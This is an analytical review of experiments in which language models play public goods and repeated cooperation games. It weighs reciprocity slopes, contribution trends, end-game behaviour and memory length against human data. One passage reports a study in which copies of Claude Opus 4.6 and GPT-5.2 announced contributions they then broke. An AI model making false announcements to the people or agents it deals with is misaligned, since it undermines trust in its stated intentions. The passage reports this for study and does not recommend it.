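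The standard error of 0.17 at 7B is also too large to be an ordinary standard error from 220 separate answers. The answers would have to scatter around the line by about 16 tokens, which is impossible when they all lie between 0 and 20. Teo probably averaged the twenty answers for each amount and fitted the line to the eleven averages. The averages would then lie about 3.6 tokens from the line, more than chance variation in twenty answers would normally produce. The 7B model's responses may therefore jump, or rise and then fall like those of hump-shaped players, and a straight line would describe them badly.

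Teo compares these slopes with a human band of 0.5 to 0.7, which he attributes to Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr without explaining how he derived it. The band can't describe all the students in their sample, because only about half were conditional cooperators and most of the others were free riders, whose slope is close to zero. If the conditional cooperators had slopes of 0.5 to 0.7, the average for the whole sample would be nearer 0.3. In that case, the 32B model resembles a typical conditional cooperator, and the 7B model resembles the average student, though its estimate is uncertain. The match is weaker for other people, such as the conditional cooperators among the Honduran villagers, whose slope in ordinary play was about a third.

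The models also answered a different question from the students. The students' tables affected their earnings, while nothing depended on Qwen's answers. Teo's prompt describes a ten-round game with the same participants throughout, in which even a selfish player may match the others to keep them giving. The slope may therefore reflect a plan for later rounds as well as a taste for fairness.

Teo interprets a steeper slope as deeper reasoning, an idea borrowed from level-k theory, but this interpretation doesn't suit the game. In level-k theory, a level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, a level-1 player responds as well as possible to level-0 players, and so on. In a single round of this game, a player who wants only tokens does best by giving nothing, whatever the others do, so deeper self-interested reasoning should flatten the slope. A steep slope more likely comes from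 a norm of reciprocity that the model has learned from text, or from planning for a repeated game.

He also concludes that the models have a matching rule but don't apply it from round to round, because their giving stayed flat or rose where people's fell. The draft leaves out the intercepts, and without them this conclusion doesn't follow. Models that started below the amount at which the rule keeps giving constant would give more each round if they followed it.

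### A scripted free rider

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) also looked for matching in repeated play, in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* They tested mainly GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, so their results are now mostly of historical interest. Ten copies played twenty rounds with a multiplier of 2, so each player got back only 0.2 tokens for every token contributed, and the prompt told them to maximize their own tokens. The copies alternated between giving nothing and giving everything. They gave about 12 of their 20 tokens on average over five games, and giving rose over the rounds in the game the paper describes in detail.

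Huang and colleagues then ran a version in which one of the ten players was a script that never gave anything. A conditional cooperator should give less in such a group than in a group without the script. GPT-3.5's contributions already rose without the script, so a rise alongside the free rider would not show generosity towards it. GPT-3.5 also contributed similar amounts when they changed the rules so that the pot returned nothing. They took this as a sign that the model didn't understand the rules. It is also hard to match this behaviour to any of the human types.

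Huang and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro in a game where all ten players were copies of it, and it gave nothing in any round. A free rider would do this, but so would a conditional cooperator with an intercept of 0 in a group that opened at zero. Self-play can't distinguish the two, because no copy ever gave anything for the others to match.

### Reciprocation and forgiveness in mostly two-player games

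Affonso used every pair of consecutive rounds to calculate how often each of his 25 models cooperated after its partner had cooperated (reciprocation) and how often it did so after its partner had defected, meaning chosen the selfish option (forgiveness). The first rate minus the second gives a slope, the change in the model's cooperation when the partner's cooperation goes from none to full.

| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection | Slope | Affonso's label |
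|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 0.88 | strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 0.83 | grudge-holder |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 0.71 | strict reciprocator |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 0.60 | strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 0.49 | moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-5.3 | 34.0% | 1.8% | 0.32 | weak reciprocator |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 0.28 | moderate reciprocator |
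| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% | 0.06 | unconditional defector |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.01 | unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −0.08 | anti-reciprocator |

In the main text, Affonso describes strict reciprocators, grudge-holders, unconditional defectors and a single anti-reciprocator. His supplement adds two more types, moderate and weak reciprocators, which include eight of the 25 models. Twenty-one models cooperated at least 24 percentage points more often after cooperation than after defection.

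The formula for the resting point also applies to these rates. If two players with Claude Opus 4.6's rates both opened by cooperating, they would still cooperate about 59 per cent of the time in the tenth round, and cooperation would keep falling towards a resting point of 38 per cent. Two players with GPT-4o Mini's rates in the same game would have a similar resting point, 36 per cent, but would come close to it by the fifth or sixth round. A steep slope therefore slows the decline without preventing it. This calculation assumes that the rates stay constant throughout the game, which may not be true.

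Affonso likens strict reciprocators to tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. He likens grudge-holders to grim trigger, which defects for the rest of the game once the partner defects. His two rates can't distinguish these strategies, because both have a forgiveness rate of zero. They differ in how they respond when a partner defects and then returns to cooperating, which he doesn't measure separately. He also calls GPT-4.1 a strict reciprocator, although its forgiveness rate is below 3 per cent, his cut-off for a grudge-holder.

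Another weakness is that Affonso pools ten games. A model might always cooperate in the mildest prisoner's dilemma and never in the harshest, whatever its partner does. Against partners who copy its moves, it would mostly cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection, so the pooled results would make it look reciprocal even though it wasn't responding to anyone. The strategy method avoids this because the experimenter sets what the others give. Affonso's results with partners who never change their move are more convincing for the same reason. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's larger models always cooperated with a scripted player who always cooperated, and cooperated far less with one who always defected.

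Llama 3.3 70B's reversed response may also come partly from the crowded-bar game, one of the ten games, where it is sensible to do the opposite of what the others did last time. Without separate rates for each game, it is impossible to tell how much that game contributes.

These rates are indirect evidence about public goods games, because most of the pooled games have two players, and a player can easily identify a partner who defects and respond. In a group of four, a player who gives less to punish one free rider also hurts the two who gave. Affonso's three public goods games have four players, but it is unclear how he scored either the model's contributions or the others' as cooperation.

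### A group that looks human and players who don't

People's matching rules could differ from a model's even when the group averages agree. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, tested this by repeating a large earlier experiment with people, using models as the players. Each player has a fixed position in a network and chooses one action each round towards all their neighbours. In the models' prompts, the cooperative action was called green and the selfish one brown. Two neighbours who both choose green earn 7 points each. If only one chooses green, that player earns nothing and the other earns 10. If both choose brown, neither earns anything. The game is a prisoner's dilemma with several partners at once. It resembles a public goods game in that one choice affects a whole group, but it has no shared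 pot.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues first tested nine open models on a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each. The models cooperated at very different rates, and the researchers chose Llama 4 for the remaining tests because its average was closest to people's, so some of the agreement in averages comes from that choice. Llama 4's cooperation also fell early and then levelled off, as people's did, which the selection didn't guarantee. It ended up at 29 per cent on the grid, against 37 per cent for people.

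On the grid, individual cooperation rates varied more among people than among the copies of Llama 4, with standard deviations of 17 and 7 percentage points. When the researchers reshuffled everyone's neighbours each round, the gap widened to 21 points against 5. The spreads were nearly equal, at 16 and 15 points, only in a fixed, irregular network in which some players had two neighbours and others as many as sixteen. One likely reason is that an irregular network puts identical copies in different situations, which leads them to behave differently.

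Llama 4 and people differed more in how they matched their neighbours. Among people, the chance of cooperating rose roughly in a straight line with the share of neighbours who had cooperated in the previous round, with separate lines for players who had just cooperated and players who had just defected. Llama 4's response was usually steeper and less regular. On the grid, after defecting, it became less likely to cooperate as more of its neighbours cooperated, the reverse of the human pattern. After it had cooperated, its chance of cooperating again typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points.

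Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also replaced a fifth of the players with ones who chose at random, since some of the original participants may have done the same. This cut the typical gap after cooperation from about 40 points to 26 on the grid, but the rules still differed. Varying the copies' temperature or giving them short personal descriptions, such as gender or being a student, made little difference. The researchers would accept such a simulation for forecasting a group average under similar conditions, but not for predicting how individuals would respond to a change in incentives.

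### Why copies of one model are not a population

Several models behave like conditional cooperators, including Qwen 2.5 32B in a public goods game, and the larger Claude models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 in mostly two-player games. GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini behave like free riders in Affonso's tests. The small Qwen 2.5 1.5B is the best candidate for an unconditional contributor. Its contributions rise only slightly when others contribute more, and in Teo's ordinary games its instruction-tuned version still gave about 13 of 20 tokens in the last round.

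These labels describe how a model behaves under one prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100 of Li and Shirado's single-round games, yet Affonso classes it as an unconditional defector. People's types also shift, as some Honduran villagers' did, but few people would go from always giving to almost never giving because the instructions changed.

A type also describes how one person behaves over several decisions, and sampling one model many times does not reproduce it. Suppose half the players in a room always give everything and the other half never give. Copies of a model that gives everything with a probability of 50 per cent each round, and otherwise nothing, would give the same amount on average in any one round. After ten rounds, each person will have given either ten times or not at all, while nearly all the copies will have given between two and eight times. The groups would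 also develop differently, because a person who always gives keeps giving alongside a free rider, while each copy could give everything or nothing in the next round.

The strategy method has the same limitation. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr had a separate table from each person, so they could count how many people were of each type. Teo's single slope for each model and temperature averages over hundreds of separate replies. A model that matched the others exactly in half its replies and gave nothing in the other half would have a slope of 0.5, the same as a model that always gave half of what the others gave.

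The copies' lack of variety was clearest in a second game Teo tested, in which players choose a number between 0 and 100 and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. People's guesses form several clusters and average about 37, while Qwen 2.5 32B answered 44.44 almost every time, at every temperature. For the public goods game, Teo compared the models' contributions with the St. Gallen data using a statistic that is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The six model sizes averaged between 0.40 and 0.52. Raising the temperature spread the answers more widely around a single typical value but didn't produce separate groups of givers and free riders.

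Pooling model copies that ran with different settings raised the measured spread from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human figure of 0.200. Such a pool may match the human range of contributions and still lack distinct types of player. To establish types, an experimenter would have to follow each player over many rounds and check that generous players stay generous and that players who match others' contributions keep doing so.

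## How do contributions change over the rounds when models play each other?

In the St. Gallen sessions that Teo used as a human comparison, average giving fell, as usual in these games, by 0.91 tokens a round, or about 8 of the 20 tokens between the first round and the tenth. In his groups of four Qwen 2.5 copies, average giving rose at all six model sizes, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, or one to two tokens over a whole game. It rose fastest with the smallest model, but the rate did not consistently rise or fall with size among the other five.

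Teo ran regressions across his 360 combinations to see which settings affected contributions, including the first-round contribution and the average over rounds 6 to 10, which he calls the settling level. Instruction tuning had the largest effect on the first round. If his coefficients are fractions of the endowment, as their size suggests, the instruction-tuned versions gave about 5 tokens more than the base versions in the first round and about 3 tokens more in rounds 6 to 10. Teo suggests that instruction tuning makes a model more inclined to cooperate. But the two versions also received different prompts. He asked the instruction-tuned versions for a number and had the base versions continue a text that stopped just before the contribution.

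Model size had no clear effect on opening contributions, but larger models settled at lower ones. By the same reading of the coefficients, the 32B model settled about 2 tokens below the 0.5B model. The wording of the prompt made no difference on average, although describing the game as a competition led larger models to give less and smaller ones to give more. Contributions fell over the rounds in only a few combinations, all with the 3B model under the competitive wording, and by at most 0.63 tokens a round.

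None of the settings reproduced the spread of human contributions either. In a typical round, the models' contributions would have to shift by an average of 4.5 to 6.5 tokens each, depending on model size, to match those of the St. Gallen students.

### Does a rising path mean that a model ignores the others?

Teo concludes that a model picks a level of giving when it recognizes the type of game, and then keeps to it without revising its beliefs about the other players. The upward drift in contributions can't establish this, because partial matchers also give more each round if they start below their resting point, *a*/(1 − *b*).

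Teo's figures allow a rough check. Under neutral wording, the instruction-tuned 32B model gave 8.0 tokens in the last round, and its slope in the strategy method was between 0.47 and 0.70. With that slope, contributions would settle at 8 tokens if the model gave between 2.4 and 4.2 tokens when the others gave nothing, which is believable for a conditional cooperator. The 7B model ended at 15.6 tokens with a slope of about 0.3. To settle there, it would have to give 10 to 12 tokens when the others gave nothing, which would make it closer to an unconditional contributor. Teo collected twenty replies for the case where the others give nothing at each model and temperature, so he could test both explanations by publishing them.

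The differences between the 24 groups in each combination could also help show whether a model holds one level or matches the others' contributions, since some groups must have opened higher than others by chance. If it holds one level, a group that opened 3 tokens above the usual level should return to it in the second round. If it matches with a slope of 0.6, the group should still be 1.8 tokens above that level in the second round and 1.1 in the third. Teo also wrote a prompt that asked the model to predict what the others would give next, the most direct test of whether it revises its beliefs, but he reports no results from it.

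*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares language models with a scripted conditional cooperator in the same environment. The script follows a rule based on the work of Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr. The scripted player's giving fell from 48 per cent of the endowment to 7 per cent, much as people's does. Of the eleven language models with complete data, seven gave more at the end of the game than at the start, three gave the same amount, and only one gave less. Eight of the eleven started within a margin that the researchers had fixed in advance, but none was within it in the last round, so comparing only first rounds would have made most of these models look like good substitutes for people.

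The script's human-like matching rule produced the human decline in that environment. The ten models whose contributions didn't decline must follow a different rule, but it could still be a matching rule that settles at a higher contribution level. Contributions from a second script, which repeats choices that have earned well, fell by only 3 percentage points, so simple trial and error wouldn't have produced the decline.

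Contributions that never change are especially hard to interpret. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), one agent gave exactly 10 tokens in each of 15 rounds and wrote that this kept to the group's norm. Everyone else was also giving 10, so an unconditional contributor and a player who matched the others exactly would have behaved identically.

### Falling contributions in groups of three

Contributions fell in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), which tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4o. Three copies of the same model played ten rounds and knew the number of rounds in advance. In each round, a player either contributed 10 points or kept them. The multiplier was 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9, which greatly changed how much a player lost by contributing.

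| Multiplier | Return to the giver per point | Giver's loss from contributing 10 | Group's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.37 | 6.33 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 10 |
| 2.9 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 19 |

All three models gave more when the multiplier was higher. Depending on the condition, about 40 to 60 per cent of players contributed at the start, and the rate then fell. It usually started higher in English and fell smoothly, while in Vietnamese, under the same rules, it dropped sharply in the first few rounds and ended lower. By the last rounds, the three copies were mostly making the same choice, to keep their points.

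The opening rate is harder to compare with the human one because the prompts gave players a cooperative or a selfish personality and told them to maximize their own payoff. Under the selfish personality, GPT-4o never contributed, Mistral Large contributed about 1 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Haiku about 2 per cent. If the curves combine both personalities, the opening rate depends heavily on how many players received each one. Selfish players would also lower the contributions of group members who match what others give, as a scripted free rider would.

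The samples are small as well. Huynh and colleagues planned ten games for each condition, but their curves are averages of eight games for Claude, ten for Mistral and six for GPT-4o. With six games of three players, one decision changes a round's rate by more than 5 percentage points.

### Three models under the same rules

The clearest evidence that the direction of change depends on the model comes from *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment about broken promises. Five copies of a model played ten rounds of a public goods game with 5 tokens a round and a multiplier of 1.5, so each token returned 0.3 to the giver. The researchers ran 20 games for each of three models and told every player to maximize its own payout. In each round, a player made a private plan, announced a contribution to the others and then chose what to give. After the round, it rated its trust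 in each of the others, and the next prompt included those ratings.

Shi and colleagues report average earnings round by round, from which the average contribution follows. Each token put in the pot becomes 1.5 tokens, so it adds 0.5 to the group's total. Average earnings are therefore 5 plus half the average contribution, and

$$\text{average contribution} = 2 \times (\text{average earnings} - 5)$$

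Applied to their figures, this gives the following contributions, in tokens out of 5:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 6 | Round 8 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.98 | 1.24 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.52 | 1.90 | 2.14 |

Llama 4 Maverick contributed 40 per cent of its endowment in the first round. Its contributions then fell to 8 per cent, quickly at first and then more slowly, as they would in a group where each player matches only part of what the others give. GPT-5.2 gave almost nothing except for a brief rise in the second and third rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 started at zero and reached 43 per cent by the end.

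In the first round, every copy of Claude announced a contribution that it then didn't make. The share of broken announcements fell to 17 per cent in the second round and 8 per cent in the last, while the average trust rating rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. GPT-5.2's share of broken announcements also fell, from 97 per cent to 5 per cent, but its contributions fell to almost nothing. Announcements can therefore become more honest whether or not contributions collapse.

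From the fourth round on, Claude's averages closely follow a simple matching rule, in which each round's average is 0.5 tokens plus 0.8 times the previous round's. The rule predicts each of the last six rounds to within 0.05 tokens, and under it contributions would level off at 2.5 tokens, half the endowment. A group can therefore give more every round while its members respond strongly to one another. The rule fails in the first three rounds, because it predicts 0.5 tokens after an opening average of zero, and the second round's average was also zero. The announcements may have started the rise. The averages could also hide differences between groups. If eight or nine of the twenty groups gave everything and the rest gave nothing, the round 10 average would be nearly the same as if all twenty gave about 2 tokens each.

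### When the model writes a whole strategy

In all these experiments, the model received a new prompt every round. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead had the model choose a complete strategy before the game. The model was first given the rules and described a strategy in words, then turned it into a short computer program in response to a second prompt. The programs played 20 rounds against one another without further input from the model. This takes little enough computation to allow groups of up to 256 players, and a person can read each program before it plays.

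Willis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write programs to play the public goods game. Each model wrote 512 programs from prompts asking for a collective strategy, in words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and 512 from prompts asking for a selfish one. A program could only contribute or keep its endowment, and after each round it received the number of other players that had contributed, but not which ones. The multiplier was always 2.

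Contributions can stay level across rounds even when every player responds to what the others do, as two of the published programs show. A typical collective program from Claude Haiku 4.5 contributes in the first round, and again whenever at least half of the others did so in the previous round. Otherwise, it contributes with a probability of between 25 and 70 per cent. Four copies of it would contribute in all 20 rounds. A typical selfish program from the same model keeps its endowment in the first two rounds and the last one. In the other rounds it may contribute, but only if at least two of the others did so in the previous round. Four copies of it would never contribute.

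The first round also mattered when Willis and colleagues mixed selfish and collective programs. They scored each group from 0, if nobody ever contributed, to 1, if everyone always did, which in this game equals the share of decisions that were contributions. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, the score collapsed when the share of collective programs was around 40 per cent, and groups with a majority of GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish programs scored close to 0. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's selfish programs did fairly well even without any collective ones, which Willis and colleagues attribute to their greater readiness to contribute in the first round.

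Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who choose a model and an attitude and tend to copy others who earn more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, groups of four scored 65 per cent of the maximum, and 40 per cent of users still preferred collective programs. Groups of 64 scored 4 per cent, and 11 per cent of users preferred collective programs. Willis and colleagues conclude that larger groups carry a greater risk. But the multiplier stayed at 2, so a contributor got back half of each token in a group of four and only about 3 per cent in a group of 64. The simulation therefore can't separate the effect of a larger group from that of a much lower return.

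### A group that has to reach a target

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the 2025 study of groups of three, tests a variant in which a group can lose its savings if it contributes too little. Six players start with 40 units each and give 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, everyone loses their savings with a probability *p* that they know in advance.

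The pool isn't multiplied, so the only benefit of giving is to avoid the loss. An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 a round, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, for an average of 40 × (1 − *p*). The two payoffs are equal when *p* is one half. A group earns more on average by giving nothing when *p* is lower, and by reaching the target exactly when *p* is higher. Groups of people reach the target mostly when the risk is high.

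Huynh and colleagues had five models (Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) play copies of themselves at eleven levels of risk, with ten games per model at each level. Four of the five gave approximately the equal share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, where a contribution can only lose money.

The prompt probably encouraged this by calling the pool a "climate account", saying that the group must reach the target and hinting twice at an equal split. Replacing the moral language with neutral terms didn't change the pattern. When the prompt added that only the player's own cash mattered, most models gave less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little at low risk to giving the equal share at high risk. In separate prompts, several models correctly worked out which choice had the higher expected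 payoff at each risk level, yet their contributions barely changed.

Huynh and colleagues also put each model in a group with five scripted players. In some groups the scripted players never gave, so the target was out of reach, and in others they always gave 4, which met the target without the model's help. The model does best by giving nothing in either case, but no model did so consistently, and two kept giving after the outcome was settled. When two different models shared a group, a player that stopped giving in the last round often caused the group to miss the target if the others gave exactly an equal share. In a population of six, simulated imitation of higher earners favoured the model that gave least, but in a population of 30 with changing groups, it favoured one that gave exactly an equal share when the risk was moderate or high.

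This is better evidence of a fixed habit than Teo's upward drift, because the researchers changed the stakes and the partners and most models barely reacted. It applies less directly to ordinary public goods games. A target of 120 divided among six players and ten rounds gives 2 units per player per round, so a model can find a sensible-looking constant answer by division. Ordinary games have no such number, and models' contributions in them vary much more.

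### Why the paths differ

| Study | Models | Players and return per token | Opening | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teo | Qwen 2.5, six sizes | 4 players, 0.4 | instruction-tuned about 5 tokens above base | rises by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round |
| Huynh and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large, GPT-4o | 3 players, 0.37 to 0.97, all or nothing | about 40 to 60% | falls |
| Shi and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick | 5 players, 0.3 | 40% | falls to 8% |
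| Shi and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 5 players, 0.3 | 5% | brief rise to 20%, then close to 0 |
| Shi and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 players, 0.3 | 0% | rises to 43% |
| Willis and colleagues | programs by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini | 4 to 256 players, 0.5 to 0.008, all or nothing | depends on the attitude in the prompt | depends on the opening and the mix of programs |
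| Huynh and colleagues, 2026 | five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 players, a target instead of a return | – | about half the endowment over the game for four of the five |

The multiplier doesn't explain whether contributions rise or fall over the rounds. At the lowest multiplier in the groups of three, each token returned 0.37, almost the same as the 0.4 in Teo's game, yet contributions fell in one experiment and rose in the other. Within the 2025 study, a higher multiplier raised contributions at most stages of the game. Group size also explains little, since the three ordinary public goods experiments used groups of three, four and five. Huang and colleagues' ten GPT-3.5 players had a return of only 0.2 per token, and their contributions rose.

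Contributions may fall faster when players must give everything or nothing, because a player can't match a slight drop by going from, say, 12 tokens to 10. Once one player in a group of three keeps its points, the other two may both switch to keeping theirs, which would fit with those groups converging on the same choice. But Llama 4 Maverick's contributions also fell, even though it could give any whole number of tokens from 0 to 5.

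The goal stated in the prompt does not fully explain why contributions fell in some studies and not in others. Both studies that found a decline told players to maximize their own earnings, while only one of Teo's three wordings did. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Huang and colleagues' GPT-3.5 players were also given that instruction, and they gave more each round. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, only the 3B version's contributions declined under the competitive wording.

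The remaining factor is the model itself, which is the only thing Shi and colleagues changed. Contributions by Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 moved in opposite directions under identical rules, but the experiment doesn't show whether each model's contributions would move the same way under other rules. An easy way to find out would be to run Llama 4 Maverick with Teo's neutral prompt and no announcements, and Qwen 2.5 with the promise stage.

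## What do the length of the game and the record of past rounds change?

In most of the repeated games described so far, the players knew which round would be the last, and each prompt listed every earlier round. Changing either condition can alter what a self-interested player should do.

### Why a known last round should end giving

The classroom game has four players, 20 tokens a round and a return of 0.4. If it lasts ten rounds, the giver loses 0.6 tokens for each token given in the tenth, and nobody can respond afterwards, so a player who cares only about tokens gives nothing. Everyone can work this out, so everyone knows that nobody will give in round ten, however generous round nine was. Giving in round nine therefore can't earn anything later, so selfish players give nothing then either. The same argument, called backward induction, applies to round eight and so on back to the first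 round.

The argument holds only if each player believes that the others are selfish, that the others believe the same, and so on. If some players might be conditional cooperators, a selfish player can profit by giving early to keep them giving, then stopping near the end. The economist David Kreps and colleagues analysed this kind of reputation-building in 1982.

If the last round is uncertain, backward induction has no starting point. Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another one, and that each player gives all 20 tokens as long as everyone did so in the round before, and otherwise gives nothing. Everyone then earns 32 a round. A player who keeps the tokens earns 44 once and 20 in every later round, which is a gain of 12 now and a loss of 12 in each later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so giving pays if δ is at least one half. For other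 games of this kind, with multiplier *m* and group size *n*, the condition is

$$\delta \ge \frac{1 - m/n}{m - m/n}$$

An uncertain end makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If nobody else ever gives, a selfish player still does best by giving nothing, however long the game lasts. The rule above needs only one round of memory, so in theory a player gains nothing from a longer record.

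### What models do when the end is near

Teo gave the Qwen 2.5 models the same public goods game with different sentences about its length. One version had ten rounds, and another had an 80 per cent chance of a further round after each one. The instruction-tuned 32B model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more in the open-ended version, depending on the temperature. The smaller models, and the base models at every size, contributed about the same in both.

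The 32B model's extra giving in the open-ended game fits the theory. With an 80 per cent chance of continuing, a player can expect four more rounds, so someone who stops giving in a fully cooperative group gains 12 tokens at once but can expect to lose 48 over those rounds. The open-ended game lasts five rounds on average, half as long as the fixed one, so the extra giving wasn't a response to a longer game.

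Teo then added the line "This is the final round." The 32B model still gave its usual amount at all but one temperature, and he treats the exception as noise. People usually give somewhat less in the last round, and selfish players should give nothing. He concludes that the model has learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation, but doesn't reason backwards from the final round.

The final-round test is weaker evidence than the comparison of lengths. The published prompt describes a ten-round game and lists only two past rounds, but the added line announces the final round. If the model received all three statements together, the prompt was contradictory. The neutral wording also set no goal, and a model that contributes because sharing seems appropriate has no reason to stop in the last round. The test would be stronger if the line came after nine recorded rounds and the prompt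 included an instruction to maximize earnings.

Affonso examined last rounds in larger models, pooling results from repeated cooperation games, most of them prisoner's dilemmas. The models knew that there were ten rounds. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round of such prisoner's dilemmas, but Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in 56.3 and 56.9 per cent of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate stayed above 54 per cent through round nine, then fell to 0 in round ten. GPT-5 Nano's rate was at most 2.7 per cent in every round.

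Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, since its written reasoning mentions fairness even in the last round. He also accepts that it may not be inclined to use backward induction. The data are also consistent with Opus 4.6 responding to its partners as usual. If 59 per cent of its scripted partners cooperated in round nine, its usual rates of reciprocation and forgiveness would be enough to produce its last-round cooperation rate, so that rate would not show whether it had noticed that the game was ending.

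Gemini 3 Pro must have responded to the round number, because matching its partners, as it usually did, can't produce a drop to 0. It took only the first step of backward induction, but taking more steps would often have lowered its score. One of its scripted partners was tit-for-tat, and in a standard ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player does best against tit-for-tat by defecting only in the last round.

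Teo suggests that backward induction may appear only in models larger than the ones he tested. But size alone can't explain Affonso's results, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro are both large commercial models and behaved in opposite ways in the last round.

### Showing players 0 to 80 past rounds

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied the length of the record of past rounds and kept the chance of another round fixed. Three copies of a model played a public goods game, each choosing every round whether to give or keep one point. The multiplier was 1.5, so a point given returned half a point to the giver. Each player's prompt included the 99 per cent chance of another round and the goal of maximizing its long-run total. At that probability, a player can expect 99 more rounds, so free riding once gains half a point but risks almost 50 points from later rounds.

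Seven open models played with records of up to 80 past rounds. Each setting had three runs, which the paper mostly describes as 500 rounds long. Each player wrote brief reasoning before choosing. The table shows how often each model gave its point.

| Model | No record | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 40 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.9% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
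| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 11.2% | 100% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.2% | 0% | 74.0% | 75.0% | 59.8% | 53.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.6% | 100% | 74.9% | 60.1% | 55.1% | 50.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.8% | 90.0% | 82.6% | 63.1% | 57.1% | 45.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.2% | 46.6% | 43.5% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 72.5% | 75.4% | 23.1% | 7.3% | 4.0% |

Without a record of past rounds, six of the seven models rarely or never gave, as selfish players should when nobody can respond to their choices. A short record raised giving sharply. Beyond two rounds, a longer record reduced giving in five models and barely changed it in the other two. The decline can start well before 80 rounds. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave 75.4 per cent of the time when it saw two rounds and 23.1 per cent when it saw ten. In the usual ten-round experiment, players see up to nine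 past rounds, which may lower giving in some models.

Liu and colleagues also ran three two-player games and report that a longer record reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. That count includes every combination in which cooperation did not stay above 95 per cent at all record lengths, and in some of those it hardly changed. Mistral 7B's cooperation in the trust game, for example, fell from 37.8 per cent with a record of two rounds to 34.8 per cent with 80. The five declines in the public goods game were all at least 21 percentage points.

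People may show a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Ma and colleagues, in which players with a limited record cooperated more than players with a long one.

### The proposed mechanism and its tests

Liu and colleagues ran five kinds of test and attribute the decline to old defections that stay in the prompt. One player keeps its point, perhaps by chance, and the others respond by keeping theirs. Those responses also enter the record, so the model reads a prompt full of selfish choices and writes less about future gains from cooperation.

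They first counted words in the models' written reasoning. When the record had 80 rounds, words about the future and mutual benefit made up 50 per cent of the counted words in the combinations where cooperation stayed high, and 34 per cent in the others. This association doesn't show that the reasoning caused the cooperation, because a model that is about to keep its point would probably write less about mutual benefit anyway.

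The second test trained Mistral 7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With an 80-round record, its giving rose from 50.3 to 99.9 per cent. It also cooperated more in the three games it hadn't trained on, and in the trust game its cooperation rose from 34.8 to 100 per cent. But 98 per cent of the training examples ended with the player giving its point, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

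In the published prompts, the cooperative option is labelled A0 in the public goods game, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, so transfer between those games could be a learned preference for that label. The traveler's dilemma gives better evidence of transfer because A0 is its least cooperative choice. In that game, the trained model chose the most cooperative option 95.9 per cent of the time with an 80-round record, up from 16.6 per cent, although some runs at other record lengths collapsed.

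Mixed groups provide stronger evidence that the record itself matters. When three copies of GPT-OSS-20B played the same game, one seeing two past rounds and the other two seeing 80, the copy with the short record gave 33 percentage points more often than its partners. Replacing short-record players with long-record ones also lowered the group's earnings.

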